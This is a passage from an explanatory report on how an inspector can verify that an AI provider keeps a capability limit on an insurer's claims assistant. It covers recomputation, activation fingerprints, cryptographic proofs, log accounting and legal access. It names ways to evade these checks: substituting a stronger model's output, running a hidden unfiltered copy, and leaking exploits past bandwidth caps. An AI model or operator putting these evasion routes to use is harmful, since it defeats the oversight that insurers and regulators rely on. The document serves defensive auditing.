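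Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a set of tools of this kind for protecting its model weights and its users' data. For these tools to convince an outsider, the outsider also needs an approved list of hashes that the provider can't change alone. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research workshop, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The same evidence would also help developers detect an employee who tampered with a model in use.

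### Recomputation

An inspector can also check what the service did by doing it again:

1. The provider logs every request with its full input, output and settings, including the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.
2. Each evening, the provider gives the inspector a hash of that day's log. Altering a record later would change the hash.
3. The inspector then draws a random sample of records.
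4. The inspector reruns them on a machine with the approved configuration and compares the results.

The order matters because a provider that knew the sample in advance could alter those records first. If the weights are secret, the inspector would have to do the rerun on the provider's premises, on a machine the inspector has attested or set up from scratch.

Rerunning a request often gives slightly different results, even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order can differ between chips, and even on the same chip under a different load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered one request 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different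 answers.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each logged token is from the token the inspector's copy would have chosen. Most software picks a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for candidate *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the random number. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers exactly. Suppose the next word in a draft is either "approve" or "refer", and the temperature is 1:

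| Candidate | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| "refer" | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

The inspector's copy picks "refer". If the log has "approve", the gap is 0.4, which is too large for ordinary rounding to explain. If the totals had been 5.50 and 5.49, rounding could easily have swapped them, so the gap of 0.01 would be almost no evidence of a different configuration. The inspector caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The inspector sets the threshold by running the approved configuration on several trusted machines and measuring how much their results differ.

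In tests on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, less than a third of a claim draft, Token-DiFR almost perfectly separated honest output from that of a copy with 4-bit weights. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. When the honest baseline mixed two types of GPU, the method could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the models. The inspector should therefore use the same type of machine and software as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them.

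Other methods compare the model's activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. The inspector runs the finished text through the approved model and counts how many of the 128 values differ in order of magnitude, measured in powers of two. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28 values. A hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to always praise tacos, changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 and made no errors in their tests, though they warn that a small change to a prompt or slight further training would be much harder to detect. Activation-DiFR, a similar method from Karvonen's team, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

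A provider could get around a ceiling enforced with activation checks by having a stronger model write the answer, feeding the text through the limited model and saving the limited model's activations. The check would pass because the limited model did produce those activations when it read the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that activation fingerprints show that a text and its activations are consistent, but not which model wrote the text. Token-DiFR would usually catch this, since the stronger model's words would rarely be the ones the limited model picks with the logged seed. For the claims desk, the inspector should use Token-DiFR and treat activations as additional evidence.

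Both kinds of rerun are quick, because the model only has to read the finished text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training network that pays volunteers to generate text on their computers and uses TOPLOC to check the text up to 100 times faster than it was generated. The network can check a random sample of batches. Volunteers don't know which batches will be checked, so they risk losing their reward if they cheat on any.

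### How many records to check

Suppose 0.1% of the logged requests ran above the limit, and the inspector can recognise each violation when rerunning it. By the same calculation as for flawless test claims, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The claims desk makes about 62,500 drafts in the six months the limit lasts, so the inspector would rerun about one in twenty. Even at 20,000 tokens each, the reruns would total about 60 million tokens. Karvonen's team gives a typical price of a few dollars per million tokens, so the computation would cost a few hundred dollars, probably far less than the inspector's time.

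If the inspector recognises only half of the violations, the number of records rises from 2,995 to 5,990. A rerun that wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand would produce about three false alarms in 2,995 records, so an alarm needs a second check here too, perhaps on another machine.

Sampling works well for finding a fault that affects many requests, such as a filter that an engineer forgot to restore, but poorly for finding a single event. If just one of the 62,500 answers contained an exploit, the sample would have a 4.8% chance of including it. The inspector can improve on this by running the checks that need little compute on every record. A program can count tokens, list the tools that the assistant used and run filter 3 again on all 62,500 drafts, so that only the full rerun of the model is limited to a sample.

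### Cryptographic proofs

An inspector can use a cryptographic proof to confirm that an answer came from particular weights without rerunning the model or trusting the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof that those weights turned the prompt into the answer.

An inspector can use an old method to check the multiplication of large matrices with far less work than redoing it. Suppose the provider multiplies a matrix *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix *B* with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The correct product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the provider claims (2, 3) and (4, 8). The inspector picks a random column, say (5, 3). Multiplying *B* by this column gives (3, 8), and multiplying *A* by that result gives (19, 41). Multiplying the claimed product by the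 same column gives (19, 44), so the claimed product is wrong. An incorrect product passes only if the two results match by chance, which almost never happens when the inspector picks the random numbers from a large range. Modern systems use more elaborate random checks that cover the whole model.

Two such systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and MoonMath.ai released Sable. The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The Sable figures come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which also compares the two systems.

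| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
| Extra computation | 72 to 94 times that of normal service | 41 to 50 times that of its own integer version |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
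| Time to check | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Longest text measured | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Progress has been rapid. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. By Solberg's figures, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token. Some published figures deserve less confidence than others. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable calls its own benchmarks alpha results, and that a preprint claiming 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B doesn't describe its experimental set-up.

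An operation as small as the claims desk could afford to prove every draft. If the assistant were a 32-billion-parameter model and each claim fitted into 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove a day's 500 drafts on one GPU in 12.8 hours, at 6.4 cents each. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. The claims desk would reach that number in 40 working days, so a provider that keeps its weights secret couldn't prove every draft this way.

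FlashProve keeps the weights secret but proves less about each answer. According to Solberg, who is promoting a competing system, a FlashProve proof by default covers a single token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting covers every token in a reply, but its test is looser than checking that each was the most likely. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short as if it were complete. Sable covers every token, the seed and where the answer stops.

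Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs every step to have exactly one right result. This changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, though two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version to the claims desk, and the insurer would have to check again that that version gets 95% of drafts right.

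Help Net Security also reports Anthropic's warning that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and running code may not match exactly. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. A follow-on design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), would remove FlashProve's limit of about 16 million requests per commitment. It stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

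*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between recomputation and a full proof. The provider commits to a record of the model's intermediate results, then reveals only the entries along randomly chosen paths. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. A random path can miss a small change elsewhere in the computation, so the inspector has only some probability of catching cheating on each answer, much as with sampled records.

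For now, proofs are better suited to open models and occasional disputes than to routine use of a frontier model. They also cover only the model, so a proof that Model M produced an answer doesn't show that filter 3 checked it.

### Work that leaves no record

Even if 2,995 random records pass, the check does not cover requests that the provider never logged. A dishonest engineer could start a second copy of Model M without the filter, use it to answer requests and keep those requests out of the log. Attestation and proofs have the same gap, because the provider does not have to attest every machine or prove every answer.

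The easiest remedy is for the insurer's own network to also record each request it sends to the provider. If the insurer counts 10,500 requests in a month and the provider's log holds 10,480, someone has to explain the missing 20. This works well when the insurer wants to check the provider, but a regulator who suspects both companies needs a count that neither controls.

The inspector could route all traffic to and from the machines through a device that the inspector controls. The 500 daily drafts amount to about 2 megabytes of text. If the device lets out at most 3 megabytes a day, anyone hiding extra work has about 1 megabyte a day left to send out the results. That would prevent someone from running a large hidden service on the machines, but it would not stop them from sending out an exploit, which may take up only a few kilobytes.

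The inspector can also compare how much computing the machines could have done with how much the logged requests needed. Suppose one machine serves only the claims desk and writes 500 drafts a day, at 14 seconds each. This takes just under two hours. In the remaining 22 hours, at 100 tokens a second, the machine could write about 7.9 million tokens, enough for eleven of the 720,000-token break-ins described earlier. A server that handles many requests at once could write far more. Electricity meters would show whether the machine was working during those hours. The provider could also switch the machine off at night, or keep it busy with a known calculation whose results the inspector can check, so that any secret work would leave some of the calculation undone.

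This kind of accounting limits long secret projects but misses short ones. Generating a 1,000-token exploit takes ten seconds, or about 0.01% of a day, and no practical electricity meter could distinguish that from normal variation. Accounting is also much harder on shared machines, because a large provider spreads its customers over thousands of chips, where secret work for a claims handler would look like ordinary work for another customer. A dedicated machine would make the claims desk easier to inspect, but the insurer would pay for 22 idle hours a day.

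### What each limit leaves to measure

The right evidence depends on how the provider enforces the limit.

| Limit | What the inspector should check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | The hash of the weights, and reruns of sampled drafts | Whether the claims desk can also reach a larger model |
| Rank setting | The code that sets the rank and its highest permitted value, and reruns at that rank | How much ability the lower rank removes |
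| Token cap | Token counts in the log, added up by user and by claim | Use of other accounts, and unlogged requests |
| Router or filter | The hashes of its code and its classifier, its logged decisions, and tests with disguised requests | Requests that nobody has thought of |
| Chip throttle | The chip's identity, a signed record of commands to slow down, and the speed of a known job | Whether the provider has added more chips |

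With the rank dial, a hash of the weights is nearly useless by itself, because the file contains all the components at every setting. If the provider deletes the unused components from the insurer's copy, the hash identifies a limited model.

Attesting a router shows that the approved code and classifier are running, but not that the classifier decides correctly. Suppose an approved classifier misses one in ten disguised requests for exploits. The chip will sign the same valid statement after a miss as before it, and a rerun will repeat the miss and match the original result. Only testers who send disguised requests can measure the miss rate, and they have to repeat the test whenever the classifier changes.

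A chip throttle is harder to attest. Ma and Forzani make their controls inaccessible to software, so an ordinary attestation wouldn't include the throttle's setting. The inspector could time a known job. Full speed would show that the throttle is off, but a slow run wouldn't prove that it's on, because the provider could have slowed the job down for the inspection. To support inspections, a chip maker would have to let the chip sign its throttle setting without letting anyone change it.

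### Who could demand access

In late 2026, several laws and promises gave outsiders some access to AI developers. None was written for a limit like the insurer's.

| Source of access | What it provides | Whether it reaches a runtime limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and request access, including to source code | Possibly, if the provider relies on the limit to meet its duties under the Act |
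| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers from 2028 | Only if the limit is among the commitments the auditor examines |
| California's auditor registry | A public list of AI auditors | No; listing an auditor doesn't open anyone's servers |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at six companies | Only if a company includes the limit in the auditor's work |
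| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Only if the companies let the evaluators examine live services |

The Commission has the strongest of these powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider complies or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can fine a provider that refuses. That wording seems broad enough to cover logs and attestations. However, the power is for investigating a model and its provider's legal duties. A provider that tells the Commission it controls cyber risk by filtering exploits might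 have to show the filter running, but the power probably doesn't cover a promise made only to one insurer.

The Illinois audits come too late for a limit that expires in June 2027. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. That month, Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could check more than any remote test could, but the pledges arose from a debate about how fast to develop frontier models, so checking one customer's settings is unlikely to be a priority.

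Cryptographic proofs could eventually make such powers easier to use. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require proof that a company serves only approved models, without seeing the weights or the hardware. The regulator would still need a law that allows it to require this proof.

Insurance rules may help more than AI laws. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, and similar ones in the UK, an insurer that outsources a critical or important function must ensure that it, its auditor and its supervisor can access the supplier's information and inspect its premises. Drafting 500 claims a day might well count. Either way, the insurer has to write the access into its contract, and it has the most leverage before it signs.

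### An inspection plan for the claims desk

The plan covers the same six months as the provider's statement. The provider pays for the logs and attestations, and the insurer pays an independent inspector, who also reports to the regulator.

| When | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January | The inspector records the hashes of the weights, system prompt, settings, filter and serving software, and confirms that the December tests used the same files | The assistant doesn't start work |
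| Every connection | The insurer's software accepts drafts only from a machine with a valid attestation | Handlers write the drafts themselves |
| Every day | The provider sends the inspector a hash of the day's log, and the insurer compares the number of requests with its own count | The provider explains every missing or extra record by the next day |
| Every month | The inspector runs the filter and token counts on every record, and reruns 500 random requests in full | The inspector repeats the check on a second machine and suspends the assistant if the result stands |
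| Every three months | Testers with a handler's access try new ways to get an exploit, and the inspector makes a surprise visit to check seals and firmware | A working exploit or a broken seal suspends the assistant |

The monthly samples total 3,000 reruns, enough for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.1% of logged requests throughout the six months. A fault that affects 1% of requests would have a 99% chance of appearing in a single month's sample.

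Some events call for a new check straight away:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, system prompt, filter, tool or setting | The hashes, the exploit tests and the measurement of correct drafts |
| A repair during which engineers turned the filter off | The attestation, and a review of every record from that day |
| New chips or serving software | The attestation, and the threshold for honest differences between reruns |
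| A published attack on the chip's protections | A visit to the machines, with more reruns until the maker fixes the flaw |
| A published way around the filter, or a new public model that could help a handler | The exploit tests |
| Missing log records or unexplained computation | The network and electricity records for that period |
| A sudden change in corrections or refusals | Reruns of the most recent drafts |

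If a change to the weights or settings causes the provider's statement to expire early, the handlers would write drafts themselves until the provider publishes a new statement and the inspector has checked the new configuration against it.
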